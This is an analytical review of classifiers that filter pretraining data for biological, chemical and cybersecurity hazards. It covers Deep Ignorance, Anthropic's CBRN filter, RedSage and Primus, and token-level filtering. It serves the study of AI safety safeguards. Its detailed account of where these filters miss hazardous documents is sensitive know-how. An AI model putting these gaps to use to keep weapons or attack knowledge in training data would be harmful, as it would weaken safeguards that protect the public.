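The word list flagged 69% of the harmless documents in a test but only 8.42% of the web corpus, because its specificity depends on the kind of harmless documents it is applied to. Most of the harmless documents in the test set are biology papers, rewrites of such papers, or pages chosen because they contain two of the list's terms. Most of those in the corpus are about subjects such as sport, shopping and politics, and contain no virology.

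Llama's labels allow a rough estimate of how well the list performed on the corpus itself. If 11.4% of all flagged pages are target documents, as in the sample that Llama labelled, the list correctly flagged 0.96% of the corpus, or about 3.9 million pages, and wrongly flagged 7.46%. Its false positive rate would then be about 7.5% and its precision about 11%, a quarter of the published 44%.

Recall in the corpus is harder to estimate, because Llama labelled only the pages that the list had flagged, and the paper reports no check of the other 375 million. If recall were 98% in the corpus too, the list would have missed about 80,000 target pages. If one in a thousand of the unflagged pages contained proxy knowledge, the list would have missed 375,000 pages and its recall would be about 91%. Telling these two cases apart would take a large random sample of unflagged pages.

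### Choosing a threshold

ModernBERT gives each chunk of a document a score between 0 and 1, and the filter removes the document if any chunk scores above the threshold. The average page in the pretraining corpus has about 1,200 tokens, so most pages fit into a single chunk. In longer documents, each extra chunk adds another chance of a false positive. If each harmless chunk had a 2% chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless document of 20 chunks would have a 33% chance of removal.

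The filter used a low threshold of 0.0105, which removed about 5% of the annealing documents. If the scores are accurate probabilities, the filter removes any document with more than about a 1% chance of being a target. O'Brien and colleagues did little tuning because they feared fitting the filter too closely to their own data.

The scores probably need less correction for prevalence than those of a classifier trained on an even mix of targets and non-targets. The web pages in the training data were word-list hits, and about 11% of them were targets. The classifier also scores only word-list hits in the corpus, presumably with a similar share of targets. The paper has no data on how accurate the scores are as probabilities.

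Deep Ignorance also tested the more usual threshold of 0.5, at which the filter removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents. This means the classifier confirmed about 11% of what the word list had flagged. Llama put almost the same share (11.4%) in the target class, so at this threshold the classifier seems to have reproduced Llama's overall rate, though not necessarily by choosing the same pages.

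The choice of threshold makes a large difference in the annealing text. The word list flagged 9.36% of documents there, and the classifier confirmed 22% of those at a threshold of 0.5 and 53% at 0.0105.

### The classifier's missing error rates

The paper does not give ModernBERT's precision or recall at either threshold. Its table of error rates covers only the word list, and the table is unchanged in the version O'Brien and colleagues published at ICLR. They had a test set of 30,330 labelled documents and report that ModernBERT did better than two older encoders, BERT and SciBERT, but they do not give the scores.

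Others would also have difficulty measuring the error rates from the main release. That release includes the language models, the test questions and the unfiltered training text, but not the word list or the trained classifier. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the removed documents as a precaution.

The published precision of 44% therefore applies only to the word list, not to the classifier or the two stages together. The second stage is meant to remove the list's false positives, so the complete filter should be more precise than the list on the same documents, but how much more is unknown.

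The complete filter can't have higher recall than the word list alone, because documents that the list clears never reach the classifier. Each target document that the list flags but the classifier clears lowers the filter's recall below the list's.

ModernBERT's score on the held-out documents would have been useful, but it would not have shown how well the filter works on the corpus, because two thirds of the target documents in the test set are rewrites and Llama labelled the web pages. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the filter's accuracy on the pretraining and annealing text, because labelling enough of it would have been too difficult.

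### Results from the trained models

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, changing only the filtering. They tested the models on two versions of the WMDP biology questions that make guessing harder. One drops questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and the other hides the options from the model. The unfiltered model averaged 39.66% on these. Four filtered models, which used either the word list alone or both stages (at 0.0105) in each training phase, averaged between 29.90% and 30.97%, where chance is 25%. On four general tests, the filtered models averaged between 55.53% and 57.88%, compared with 56.05% for the unfiltered model.

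These results are also indirect evidence about the classifier. The model card for EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* includes a result that is not in the paper, for a model whose training text was filtered with the classifier at a threshold of 0.5. The table compares models trained with the same filter in both phases.

| Filter | Pretraining documents removed | Annealing documents removed | WMDP biology average | General average |
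|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 39.66% | 56.05% |
| Word list, then classifier at 0.5 | 0.94% | 2.02% | 33.70% | 55.83% |
| Word list, then classifier at 0.0105 | Not reported | 4.96% | 30.50% | 57.37% |
| Word list alone | 8.42% | 9.36% | 29.90% | 55.53% |

The unfiltered model scored 14.7 points above chance. Filtering at a threshold of 0.5 cut that margin by about 40% while removing less than 1% of the pretraining documents. The documents the classifier flagged most confidently therefore contained a disproportionate share of the material the exam tests.

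Lowering the threshold to 0.0105 reduced the test score by another 3.2 points. Documents that the classifier scored between the two thresholds apparently contain much relevant knowledge, which suggests that it misses many target documents at 0.5. Removing every document that matched the word list reduced the test score by only another 0.6 points. With about a thousand questions in each version, chance alone could explain that difference, so the documents that the classifier scored below 0.0105 seem to add little.

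Each figure comes from a single trained model, so another run might change the gaps somewhat. The comparison also does not reveal target documents that the word list missed, because those stayed in every model's training text.

O'Brien and colleagues argue more broadly from the same results that if filtering brings a model close to chance on the exam, the filter's recall must be high enough. This is good evidence for the subjects on the exam but weaker evidence for biological threats in general, because the filter was trained on the collection of papers that also supplied the exam's questions. A low score also doesn't rule out many false positives, since removing all virology from the corpus would lower the score too, whether or not the removed pages were dangerous.

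### What the filter cost

O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the two-stage filter used 2.62 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, or 0.83% of the 3.14 × 10²² used to train one model. In the main text they attribute the 0.83% to running ModernBERT, but their breakdown shows that it covers all the preparation as well:

| Step | Share of the filter's operations |
|---|---|
| Rewriting papers with Llama | 51% |
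| Labelling with Llama | 17% |
| Training ModernBERT | 2% |
| Scoring the flagged documents | 29% |

Scoring the documents took about 0.25% as many operations as training a language model. The preparation is done only once, so it would take up a smaller share of the computation if a developer filtered a much larger corpus with the same classifier. The estimate for rewriting assumes the 70-billion-parameter Llama was used. Another passage in the paper mentions a version with 8 billion parameters, which would have needed roughly a ninth as many operations.

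Filtering looks larger relative to training when measured in GPU hours instead of operations. The complete run took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, or 2,880 GPU hours, which is 18% of the roughly 15,600 it took to train a model. The two measures probably differ because a small encoder does not keep such powerful processors busy, and because word matching is work for CPUs. Better engineering could presumably close much of the gap.

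### What the filter removed

Most documents the filter removed from the annealing text were scientific papers, typically on biomedicine, public health or virology. Web pages were the second most common type. Deep Ignorance prints twelve of the removed documents, two chosen at random from each of six sources. All twelve went through both stages of the filter, with the threshold at 0.0105.

| Source | Removed documents |
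|---|---|
| Scientific papers | An abstract on possible infectious causes of Crohn's disease; an abstract on gene regulation in hepatitis B patients |
| Web pages | A report on immune cells in transplanted airways; a news story on oil prices and the Omicron variant |
| Wikipedia | An article on a basketball tournament that COVID-19 cut short; an article on combining antibiotics |
| StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer forums | A question on sequencing RNA from single cells; a question on protecting software from reverse engineering |
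| Flan, a set of instruction-following exercises | A French translation exercise that mentions drought monitoring; a summary of an article on deadly viruses |
| Camel, a set of science questions and answers | An answer on proteins in prostate cancer; an answer on improving the antibiotic amoxicillin |

None of the twelve explains how to make, alter or spread a pathogen. Most are about disease or medicine, which is consistent with training the classifier on papers sorted largely by subject. A few contain hardly any biology. The software question must have contained two of the list's terms and scored above 0.0105, but the paper does not identify them.

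Twelve documents are far too few to estimate precision, especially since each source contributed two regardless of how many of its documents the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues looked at more documents than they printed, and they say the filter probably has a high false positive rate. They report that it often flags non-technical pages about COVID by mistake. Llama's prompt had favored flagging COVID text only if it was technical, and the classifier may have learned a broader version of that rule. The translation exercises are another likely source of errors, because the classifier's training data was all in English.

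The second-stage classifier cleared a large share of the StackExchange forum documents that the word list had flagged, but removed most of the flagged papers and web pages. O'Brien and colleagues still judged that most of the forum documents it removed were false positives. Forum posts that contain biological terms are rarely about biological threats, so a classifier can clear most of them and still be wrong about most of the rest.

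The developers were willing to accept these errors. In a blog post, O'Brien and colleagues say they were surprised that removing around a tenth of the training documents did so little harm, and that they now see removing too little as a more common concern than removing too much. Their general tests support the claim of little harm for everyday reasoning and broad factual knowledge. But those tests include few questions about infectious disease or immunology, so removing papers on hepatitis or Crohn's disease would barely change the scores. A developer who wanted a model for medical research would need to test its knowledge of these subjects directly.

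## Anthropic's comparison of six classifiers for CBRN text

O'Brien and colleagues gave no error rates for their second-stage classifier. In the same month, August 2025, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, which reports scores for several classifiers that detect text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They then tested three filters by pretraining models on the filtered text. Adding the classifier with the best test score to a filter made the filter worse.

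### Classifiers with a constitution

Chen and colleagues compare six methods, some of which have two versions. Two methods rely on a constitution, which here means a written list of the kinds of content to block and allow.

Anthropic had developed constitutional classifiers to guard conversations with its Claude models, and its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how it builds them. Staff first label uses of the model as prohibited, clearly permissible, or possibly permissible but relevant to the threat. A language model then writes example prompts and answers for each category, and the developers fine-tune (further train) another model on these examples. The classifiers that guarded Claude Opus 4 at its release in May 2025 covered only biological weapons.

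To classify documents, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on text labelled harmful or harmless. They also tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet without training it, giving it the constitution in a prompt and having it flag text that violated the rules. A second prompt used a constitution about a different aspect of CBRN weapons.

Classifiers that monitor conversations are meant to stop long, repeated assistance. Anthropic notes that they are not meant to block single facts that are easy to find, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin. But a language model can learn one fact from each of a thousand documents, so using the same rules to label pretraining data could label as safe many documents that add to a model's knowledge of weapons.

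### Holdout loss

The holdout loss method compares how well two language models predict a document, as measured by perplexity. A lower perplexity means a better prediction. A perplexity of 12 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely ones.

Chen and colleagues built a "canary" model specialised on harmful CBRN text. They labelled a document as harmful if the canary's perplexity was significantly lower than the base model's. Both models predict a cookie notice well and a string of random characters badly, so the method should flag neither. If a laboratory protocol has a perplexity of 12 under the base model and 6 under the canary, the canary gives its tokens about twice the probability on average, which suggests the protocol may be harmful.

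Probability theory explains why the comparison works. Suppose that the canary gives the true probability of a text x among harmful documents, and that the base model gives its true probability in the whole corpus. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that the document is harmful:

P(harmful | x) = prevalence × P_canary(x) / P_base(x)

Real models only approximate these probabilities, and a canary learns style as well as content. If its harmful examples were mostly technical reports, it would also predict harmless technical reports better than the base model does.

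Chen and colleagues made two versions of the canary. For one, they fine-tuned a base model on harmful documents. For the other, they put harmful documents into the prompt of a "helpful-only" model, which has not had the training that makes Claude refuse dangerous requests. The documents in the prompt make the model assign a higher probability to similar text.

### Word-based methods and relative costs

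The fastText classifier learned from labelled examples, using single words and two-word phrases. The last method matches text against a list of names associated with CBRN weapons that call for extra caution. A document's score is the density of these names, so length matters less than it does for the Deep Ignorance word list. But a short dangerous passage in a long document barely raises the density.

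| Method | Model behind it | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted constitutional classifier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Very high |
| Holdout loss | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Very high |
| Fine-tuned constitutional classifier | A model much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku | Moderate |
| fastText | Learned word and phrase representations | Orders of magnitude below the small model |
| Named entities | None | Lowest |

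Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run over an entire pretraining corpus, so it could only check documents that a cheaper method had already flagged.

### A test set written by Claude

Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents for testing the classifiers, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. A helpful-only version of the same model wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP. Each document's label therefore depends on which benchmark its question came from.

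The prompted constitutional classifier had the highest F1 score, 0.96, and the small fine-tuned one came second with 0.94. Chen and colleagues did not score the list of named entities, because they designed it to catch only specific harms.

The gap between the top two classifiers is small. On a balanced set of 1,000 documents, it would be a difference of about 20 mistakes, but Chen and colleagues do not report the size or mix of their test set. Claude 3.5 Sonnet may also have had an advantage in judging text that it, or a closely related model, had written.

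A larger problem is that the test has no news reports about a poisoning, histories of weapons programmes or papers on vaccines, which are the documents a hazard classifier is most likely to mislabel. It only compares answers to ordinary science questions with answers to questions chosen for their closeness to weapons. WMDP also has no questions on radiological or nuclear weapons, so the scores cover only the chemical and biological parts of CBRN.

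The scores also can't be converted directly into performance on web data. Suppose the fine-tuned classifier had 94% recall and 94% specificity, which would give an F1 score of 0.94 on a balanced set. If one web document in a thousand were harmful, only about 1.5% of the documents it flagged would be harmful. But Chen and colleagues read samples of the flagged documents and found that these did contain the kind of CBRN information they wanted to remove. The classifier's specificity on the web must therefore be much higher than 94%, presumably because most web pages are about neither chemistry nor biology and because the filter can use a stricter threshold. They read only flagged documents, so their check can't be used to estimate recall.

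### The best-scoring classifier made the filter worse

Chen and colleagues scanned the whole corpus with the fine-tuned classifier and built two extended filters on top of it. One added the prompted classifier as a second step, which could only clear documents that the fine-tuned classifier had flagged. The other used the list of named entities in parallel, so it could flag more documents but not clear any.

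To compare the filters, Chen and colleagues pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool, so both models in a pair trained on the same number of documents. Otherwise the filtered model might have scored lower just because it trained on less text.

The fine-tuned classifier did about equally well with and without the named entities, which suggests it already caught most of the harmful documents containing those names. When the filter used the prompted classifier as a second step, accuracy on WMDP rose slightly instead of falling, perhaps by chance or because of the documents that replaced the removed ones.

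This result is hard to reconcile with an F1 score of 0.96. If the prompted classifier had recognised nearly all the harmful documents that the first step flagged, the two-step filter would have removed them, and most of the effect on WMDP would have remained. Since the effect disappeared, the second step must have let through most of the documents that teach what WMDP tests.

Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons. Real pretraining documents may differ too much from the synthetic ones in the test. The definition of harm may also be too subtle to put into a prompt, while a fine-tuned model can learn it from examples. The second reason depends partly on the first. The same prompt did very well on the synthetic documents, so if the definition was hard to apply, the test had too few hard cases to show it.

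Anthropic had a similar problem with a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. Real conversations were often ambiguous in ways that synthetic data had not captured well, and some of those that needed further review were harmless discussions of current events.

The benchmark may explain part of the reversal. WMDP tests proxy knowledge, so a model can learn many of the answers from a virology paper that does not violate a rule against helping people make weapons. If the prompted classifier cleared such papers, it may have applied its constitution correctly without changing the WMDP score. Experts could settle this by reading a sample of the documents on which the two classifiers disagreed, but Chen and colleagues report no such comparison.

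On either explanation, F1 on the synthetic documents was a poor basis for choosing a filter. It ranked the classifiers on text that would not appear in the corpus. It also weighted precision and recall equally, although a second step that clears too many documents can cancel the effect of the first. Synthetic text may still be good enough for training. The fine-tuned classifier worked on real documents, and if Chen and colleagues followed Anthropic's usual procedure, it was trained on model-written examples.

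A better test set would consist of documents from the corpus itself, labeled by specialists, including some that the first step scored just above and just below the threshold. Pretraining a model on each filter's output is a more direct check, but it takes far more compute and measures only what the chosen exam covers.

### How 2.9 points became 33%

Chen and colleagues chose the fine-tuned classifier alone as their filter. At a threshold of 0.939, it reduced the accuracy of a medium-sized model on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%, each with a margin of ±0.4 points. That is a fall of 2.9 points. Chen and colleagues count only the accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing:

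(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67

The headline figure of 33% is the share of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing that the filtered model lost. Subtracting chance is reasonable, since no filter can be expected to push a model below it. But the unfiltered model was only 8.7 points above chance, so a one-point change in the filtered model's accuracy changes the result by more than 11 percentage points. If both accuracies were off by 0.4 points in opposite directions, the reduction would be either 25% or 41%.

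If each model guessed at random whenever it hadn't learned the answer, the unfiltered model had learned about 12 answers in every 100 and the filtered model about 8. The unfiltered model had therefore learned little of this material. Llama 4 Maverick scores far higher, and the experiment doesn't show how much knowledge the same filter would remove from a model that strong.

O'Brien, the lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, said Anthropic's results were similar to his team's. Filtering reduced the model's advantage over guessing in both studies, but the *Deep Ignorance* filters had a larger effect. By the same calculation, they removed 62% of that advantage at a threshold of 0.0105 and about 40% at 0.5. The comparison is rough because O'Brien's team used only the biology questions and trained a different model.

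Chen and colleagues do not report what share of the corpus their filter removed, so readers cannot tell whether it removed a small set of highly relevant documents, as the Deep Ignorance filter did at 0.5, or a much broader set. They also chose the threshold using the same test results they report, which tends to make that threshold look slightly better than it would in a new run.

### The harmless skills most at risk

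Accuracy on chemistry and biology questions fell most when the filter was too aggressive. Chen and colleagues therefore compared their three filters by how much each reduced WMDP accuracy for a given loss of accuracy on MMLU's chemistry and biology questions. Text on these subjects shares much of its vocabulary and many sources with text about weapons, so a classifier is most likely to produce false positives there.

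Anthropic also tested how its chosen filter affected performance on prose, code, mathematics and MMLU as a whole. Only mathematics showed signs of harm, and those results were noisy, with losses at some thresholds and gains at others. At a threshold of 0.939, performance did not drop significantly on any test of harmless capabilities.

The tests of prose and code use perplexity, which Chen and colleagues convert into a score:

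score = 2 − (perplexity with filtering / perplexity without filtering)

A score of 1 means no change, and a 2% rise in perplexity gives 0.98. This scale is much less sensitive than the one for multiple-choice questions, where losing one point on WMDP would reduce the score to about 0.89. A flat line for prose or code therefore can't be compared directly with the 33% reduction on WMDP.

As with the general tests in Deep Ignorance, a large loss in one subject can barely change the overall MMLU score. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so if they all counted equally, a 30-point drop in virology alone would lower the overall score by about half a point. Chen and colleagues give no separate result for virology, the subject where harmless and hazardous documents are hardest to tell apart.

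### What Anthropic has disclosed about its production models

The models in this study were experimental, and Anthropic has published very little about hazard labels in the training data for its commercial models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods", including deduplication and classification, but does not specify what the classifiers looked for. In October 2026, Anthropic (2026) used almost the same words for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. "Classification" could refer to quality, language, subject or hazard, and the descriptions of the training data give no definitions, thresholds or error rates.

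Anthropic treats all three newer models as able to give significant help to someone with a basic technical background who wants to build known chemical or biological weapons. It relies on automated filters to block such help in conversations, and does not assume that the models lack the knowledge, whatever its classifiers removed from the training text.

Anthropic's later post *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* refers to the CBRN filter as earlier work and calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. A developer who also wants a version for vetted virologists has to train a second model. The post proposes gradient routing, which confines dual-use knowledge to removable parts of a network. Anthropic has not used this method in any production model, and it would still need labels to determine which documents go to which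 part.

OpenAI said that for an open-weight model, it filtered out hazardous biosecurity knowledge by reusing the CBRN filters from GPT-4o (Fortune, 2025). Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep pretraining details private for competitive reasons and because of copyright concerns.

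## RedSage and Primus: finding cybersecurity text in order to train on it

Two groups that build language models for security work have used classifiers to find text to train on, whereas O'Brien's team and Anthropic used them to find text to remove. *Primus* (Yu, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection made at the security company Trend Micro. *RedSage* (Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues, 2026) describes CyberFineWeb, which researchers at Khalifa University and the universities of Bonn and Milan made for a model called RedSage. Both groups ran an encoder over FineWeb and further trained an existing model on the text the encoder selected.

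### Labels from forum tags

Suryanto and colleagues trained ModernBERT-base, a smaller version of the encoder in the Deep Ignorance filter. Their examples came from an existing dataset of 9.27 million texts from Reddit, StackExchange and the paper repository arXiv. The labels come from forum categories, tags and keywords, which a companion paper, *A Robust Cybersecurity Topic Classification Tool* (2021), calls "user defined labels". A complaint about working hours could therefore count as cybersecurity if someone posted it in a security forum. According to the release notes for that paper's data, *Dataset for A Robust Cybersecurity Topic Classification Tool* (2024), some labels are very likely wrong because nobody assigned them by hand.

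One advantage of these labels over distillation is that the classifier doesn't learn a large model's consistent mistakes. It may still learn forum users' habits, such as which questions they think belong under security.

After dropping very short texts, Suryanto and colleagues had 4.62 million training examples and about 2,460 web articles for validation. On those articles, the classifier had a precision of 93.8%, a recall of 90.2% and an accuracy of 97.3%. (They report an F1 score of 91.4%, but the precision and recall imply 92.0%.) If the precision and recall are for the cybersecurity class, about 17% of the articles were on cybersecurity, and the classifier wrongly flagged about 1.2% of the rest.

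That error rate can't hold for the whole web. At 1.2%, FineWeb's roughly 24.5 billion documents would produce about 300 million false positives, but the classifier flagged only 125 million documents in total. Like the Deep Ignorance word list, the classifier must have a higher specificity on the web than on its test documents, in this case at least 99.5%. Its precision on the web could still be much lower than 93.8%, and Suryanto and colleagues don't report checking the flagged pages.

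They don't state a threshold either. The data card, *RedSage-CFW*, lists a classifier probability for each document and a flag for whether it passed the filter, so a user could estimate the threshold from the lowest-scoring document that passed.

### How 17.2 trillion tokens became 11.7 billion

Suryanto and colleagues used 104 subsets of FineWeb, each from one Common Crawl snapshot, dating from 2013 to 2024.

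| Stage | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 24.5 billion | 17.2 trillion |
| Flagged as cybersecurity | 125 million | 89.8 billion |
| After adding general text and removing duplicates | 52 million | 46.8 billion |
| Newest quarter, used for training | 13 million | 11.7 billion |

The classifier flagged about 0.5% of the corpus by either measure. The paper also gives a figure of 0.77%, which doesn't match its own counts. Suryanto and colleagues then split the flagged text into 20 chunks by date. They added educational pages equal to 30% of each chunk's size so that the model wouldn't lose its general knowledge. They removed duplicates across the whole mixture and stopped training after five chunks to limit the cost.

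CyberFineWeb therefore mixes cybersecurity text with educational pages. If the 30% refers to tokens, the educational pages came to about 27 billion tokens before deduplication. If most of those remained afterward, they would make up around half of the final 46.8 billion. Anyone using CyberFineWeb as a sample of security writing would first need to separate the two, which the relevance flag should make possible.

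Suryanto and colleagues also plotted the share of documents flagged in each crawl. They report a steady increase over the years and attribute it to the growing importance of cybersecurity. The trend is plausible, but the chart shows only what the classifier flagged, and cybersecurity text is so rare that a small change in the false positive rate would noticeably change the flagged share. For example, if Common Crawl had begun collecting more advertisements for antivirus software, the share would rise even if people wrote no more about security than before.

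### Primus and the threshold of 0.003

Yu and colleagues started from their own collection, Primus-Seed, which has 674,848 texts. Vulnerability records, averaging 175 tokens each, make up 83% of it. The rest includes security companies' web pages, books, Wikipedia articles, and notes on malware and attackers that Trend Micro's experts had gathered from sources such as underground forums. Yu and colleagues trained TinyBERT, a compact encoder, to distinguish these texts from ten times as many random FineWeb documents.

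To choose a threshold, Primus divided FineWeb's documents into bins by score, drew 50 texts from each bin and asked GPT-4o whether each text was about cybersecurity. The share of texts about cybersecurity stayed above 60% at higher scores and fell below 50% at scores under 0.003. Primus set the threshold at 0.003 so that most of the corpus would be on topic. With 50 texts in a bin, a measured share of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the right threshold could be somewhat higher or lower.

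The paper doesn't report any human check of these labels. Trend Micro's experts did compare their own judgements with those of GPT-4o and Claude, but on a different task, rating how helpful some model-written answers were.

About half of the documents that scored near 0.003 were on topic, although a score that low would normally mean that a document is almost certainly off topic. The training examples probably explain this. The classifier learned to separate Primus-Seed from general web text, and an ordinary blog post about passwords looks more like general web text than like a vulnerability record. Some of the random negatives must also have been about cybersecurity, which would have lowered the scores of similar pages further.

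The classifier flagged 20.3 million documents containing 15.3 billion tokens. FineWeb had been deduplicated only within each crawl, so many duplicates remained, and removing them left 3.4 million documents and 2.57 billion tokens. A much stricter threshold of 0.9 would have left 0.23 billion tokens.

Yu and colleagues later ran the same classifier on Nemotron-CC, another corpus derived from Common Crawl. This time they used GPT-4o-mini to check 1,000 documents per score range. Fewer than half of those in the highest range, above 0.98, were about cybersecurity, so they discarded all documents in that range. They suggest this happened because the classifier had been trained on FineWeb. A threshold chosen on one corpus may therefore be wrong for another, even when both come from the same crawls.

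### Why one yield is six times the other

The final sizes of the two collections, 11.7 billion and 2.57 billion tokens, are hard to compare because the larger one includes general text and only the newest quarter of the material, while the smaller one is all the security text that remained after deduplication. The numbers of documents flagged are easier to compare.

| | Primus | RedSage |
|---|---|---|
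| Encoder | TinyBERT | ModernBERT-base |
| Positive examples | Vulnerability records, company pages, expert notes | Forum posts and papers with security tags |
| Threshold | 0.003 | Not stated |
| Documents flagged | 20.3 million | 125 million |
| Tokens flagged | 15.3 billion | 89.8 billion |

RedSage's classifier flagged about six times as much text as Primus's. FineWeb had grown from 15 trillion tokens to 17.2 trillion, but that explains only a small part of the difference. The training labels probably explain more. Primus-Seed has few forum posts, which cover the everyday questions and arguments that make up much of the web's writing on security.

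False positives could also explain most of the gap. The extra 105 million documents are about 0.4% of FineWeb. RedSage's validation set had roughly 2,000 articles on other subjects, so a 0.4% false positive rate would mislabel only about eight of them. That test is too small to show whether the classifier found five times as many real security documents as Primus did or mislabelled 0.4% of pages. Experts could find out by reading a few hundred of the flagged documents.

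### One label for attack and defence

Both classifiers label text by topic, and although they are narrower than the general taxonomies of WebOrganizer and Essential-Web, they put a firewall setup guide, a news report on a data breach and a working exploit with instructions in the same class. The instructions given to GPT-4o for checking Primus offered only two labels, "Cybersecurity" and "Other". The data card for CyberFineWeb notes that the corpus may include penetration-testing techniques and could be misused, but no field marks which documents contain them.

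RedSage's test scores are consistent with such a mixture. Training on CyberFineWeb alone raised the base model's accuracy by almost the same amount on questions about offensive skills (from 88.2% to 88.8%) and general security knowledge (from 83.1% to 83.6%).

The flagged share is also hard to reconcile with Mendu and colleagues' estimate that roughly 0.3% of pages are toxic because of hacking. If both figures were right and covered the same subject, more than half of the web's security writing would promote or assist crime. Their figure may include pages on cracked software or game cheats, which a cybersecurity classifier might well ignore.

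Separating the hazardous documents from the rest would require a second classifier, run only on text the topic classifier has flagged. It could use the instructions that Li and colleagues wrote for WMDP to judge whether a text has enough detail for a reader to carry out an attack. At the rate used earlier, a model with 70 billion parameters could process all 89.8 billion flagged tokens in about 6,000 H100 hours, and Primus's deduplicated text in about 180. A developer could also have the large model label a sample, then train an encoder on those labels.

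Alongside the web text, RedSage collected 4,032 documents on offensive skills, including hacking tutorials and write-ups of security competitions. These could serve as some of the positive examples that such an encoder would need, although a classifier trained on them might learn to recognise the tutorial format and miss attack methods in a research paper.

### A public classifier for offensive text

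At least one public classifier tries to separate offensive security text from defensive security text. *RedSecureBERT*, which the developer HagalazAI shares on the model-hosting site Hugging Face, is an encoder with 125 million parameters that detects offensive text, and a companion model detects defensive text. The training data has 30,746 offensive examples, 19,550 defensive ones and 130,000 others.

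On its validation set, RedSecureBERT has a precision of 96.3% and a recall of 99.1%. HagalazAI chose the 0.515 threshold on the same set and has no outside test set, so the model card calls these scores optimistic. If 17% of the validation texts were offensive, as in the training data, the false positive rate was about 0.8%. In a corpus where one document in a thousand is offensive, that rate would give a precision of about 11%. Precision would be higher on documents that a topic classifier had already selected, because offensive text is more common there, but it is also harder to distinguish offensive text from other security writing.

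The label is looser than the one in WMDP. In an example on the model card, a single sentence recommending a phishing campaign to steal employees' passwords scores 0.824, though it doesn't explain how to run one. The accompanying script also reads only the first 512 tokens of each document. When a document passes both the offensive and the defensive threshold, the script assigns it to the class with the higher score, so a guide that explains an attack and then its remedy gets only one label.

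As of late 2026, RedSecureBERT appears to be the closest public tool to a pretraining classifier for offensive cyber content. HagalazAI recommends it for sorting large corpora but reports no results from one. A topic classifier of the kind RedSage used is also available. In mid-2026, the Hugging Face profile of RedSage's lead author, Naufal Suryanto, listed a newly published cybersecurity classifier based on ModernBERT-base. Others can use it as a first stage or measure its errors.

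### Which errors matter to a builder

Someone building a training set doesn't need to find every relevant document. Suryanto and colleagues trained on only a quarter of their deduplicated text, so a classifier that found half as many documents would still have supplied twice as much as they used. *ManufactuBERT* (2025), which trains an encoder for manufacturing text, adjusted its threshold until FineWeb yielded about 10 billion tokens. With a fixed token budget like this, the builder mainly wants the selected documents to be good.

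Someone looking for hazards has the opposite concern, because a missed document stays in the corpus or goes uncounted. A variant of the F1 score can express either preference:

F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

A β above 1 gives more weight to recall than to precision, and a β below 1 does the reverse. HagalazAI chose RedSecureBERT's threshold using F2, which favors recall and so suits a search for hazards. The table applies the formula to two hypothetical thresholds for one classifier.

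| Threshold | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95% | 40% | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Loose | 40% | 95% | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

F1 rates the two thresholds as equal, but a builder would choose the strict one and a hazard searcher the loose one.

Builders of these datasets don't insist on very high precision. Yu and colleagues accepted documents from score ranges in which only about half were on topic, partly because some general text helps a model keep its other abilities. Evidence on how much quality matters is mixed. RedSage's average on a set of cybersecurity tests rose by 1.9 points after training on CyberFineWeb and by 3.6 points after training on a hand-picked collection less than a tenth the size. In Primus, the filtered web text helped more than the curated collection, though almost half of the combined gain from the two came from a single test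 on rating the severity of vulnerabilities.

Primus and Deep Ignorance used similar thresholds for opposite aims. O'Brien and colleagues set theirs at 0.0105 in Deep Ignorance to miss as few target documents as possible, whereas Yu and colleagues stopped at 0.003 in Primus because fewer than half of the documents below it were on topic. Those documents would be worth checking in a search for hazards. The amount of text rises steeply as scores fall, so even a modest share of security documents below the threshold could add up to more than the classifier selected.

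The two aims also lead to different decisions about what to publish. CyberFineWeb is free to download, unlike the documents that the Deep Ignorance filter removed. It includes each document's web address and classifier score.

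## Labelling single tokens instead of whole documents

All the classifiers described so far label whole documents, but a dangerous passage may take up only a few sentences of a long page. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) built a classifier that labels each token separately. They used medical text as a stand-in for hazardous text because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities. They wanted a model that knew little medicine but still knew biology, the most closely related subject.

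### Pages that are only partly medical

One of the paper's sample documents is an article on hydroponic farming that mentions E. coli and salmonella in a single clause. Whatever its threshold, a document classifier must either keep the whole article, including that clause, or flag it and lose the text on farming.

Short passages matter because models can learn from them. Radford and others noticed in 2019 that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, had picked up some basic French even though it was trained on English documents, only a few of which quoted a sentence or so of French.

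Many documents in FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb, mix medical text with other text. Rathi and Radford found no medical tokens in about 23% of its documents. In another 37%, more than 10% of the tokens were medical. The remaining 40% or so had a smaller share, though some of these are probably false positives, since one wrongly marked token is enough to put a document in this group. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical.

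Even the most medical pages contain a good deal of non-medical text. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) rebuilt the method and labelled 71% of the tokens as medical in a sample resembling their classifier's highest-scoring documents.

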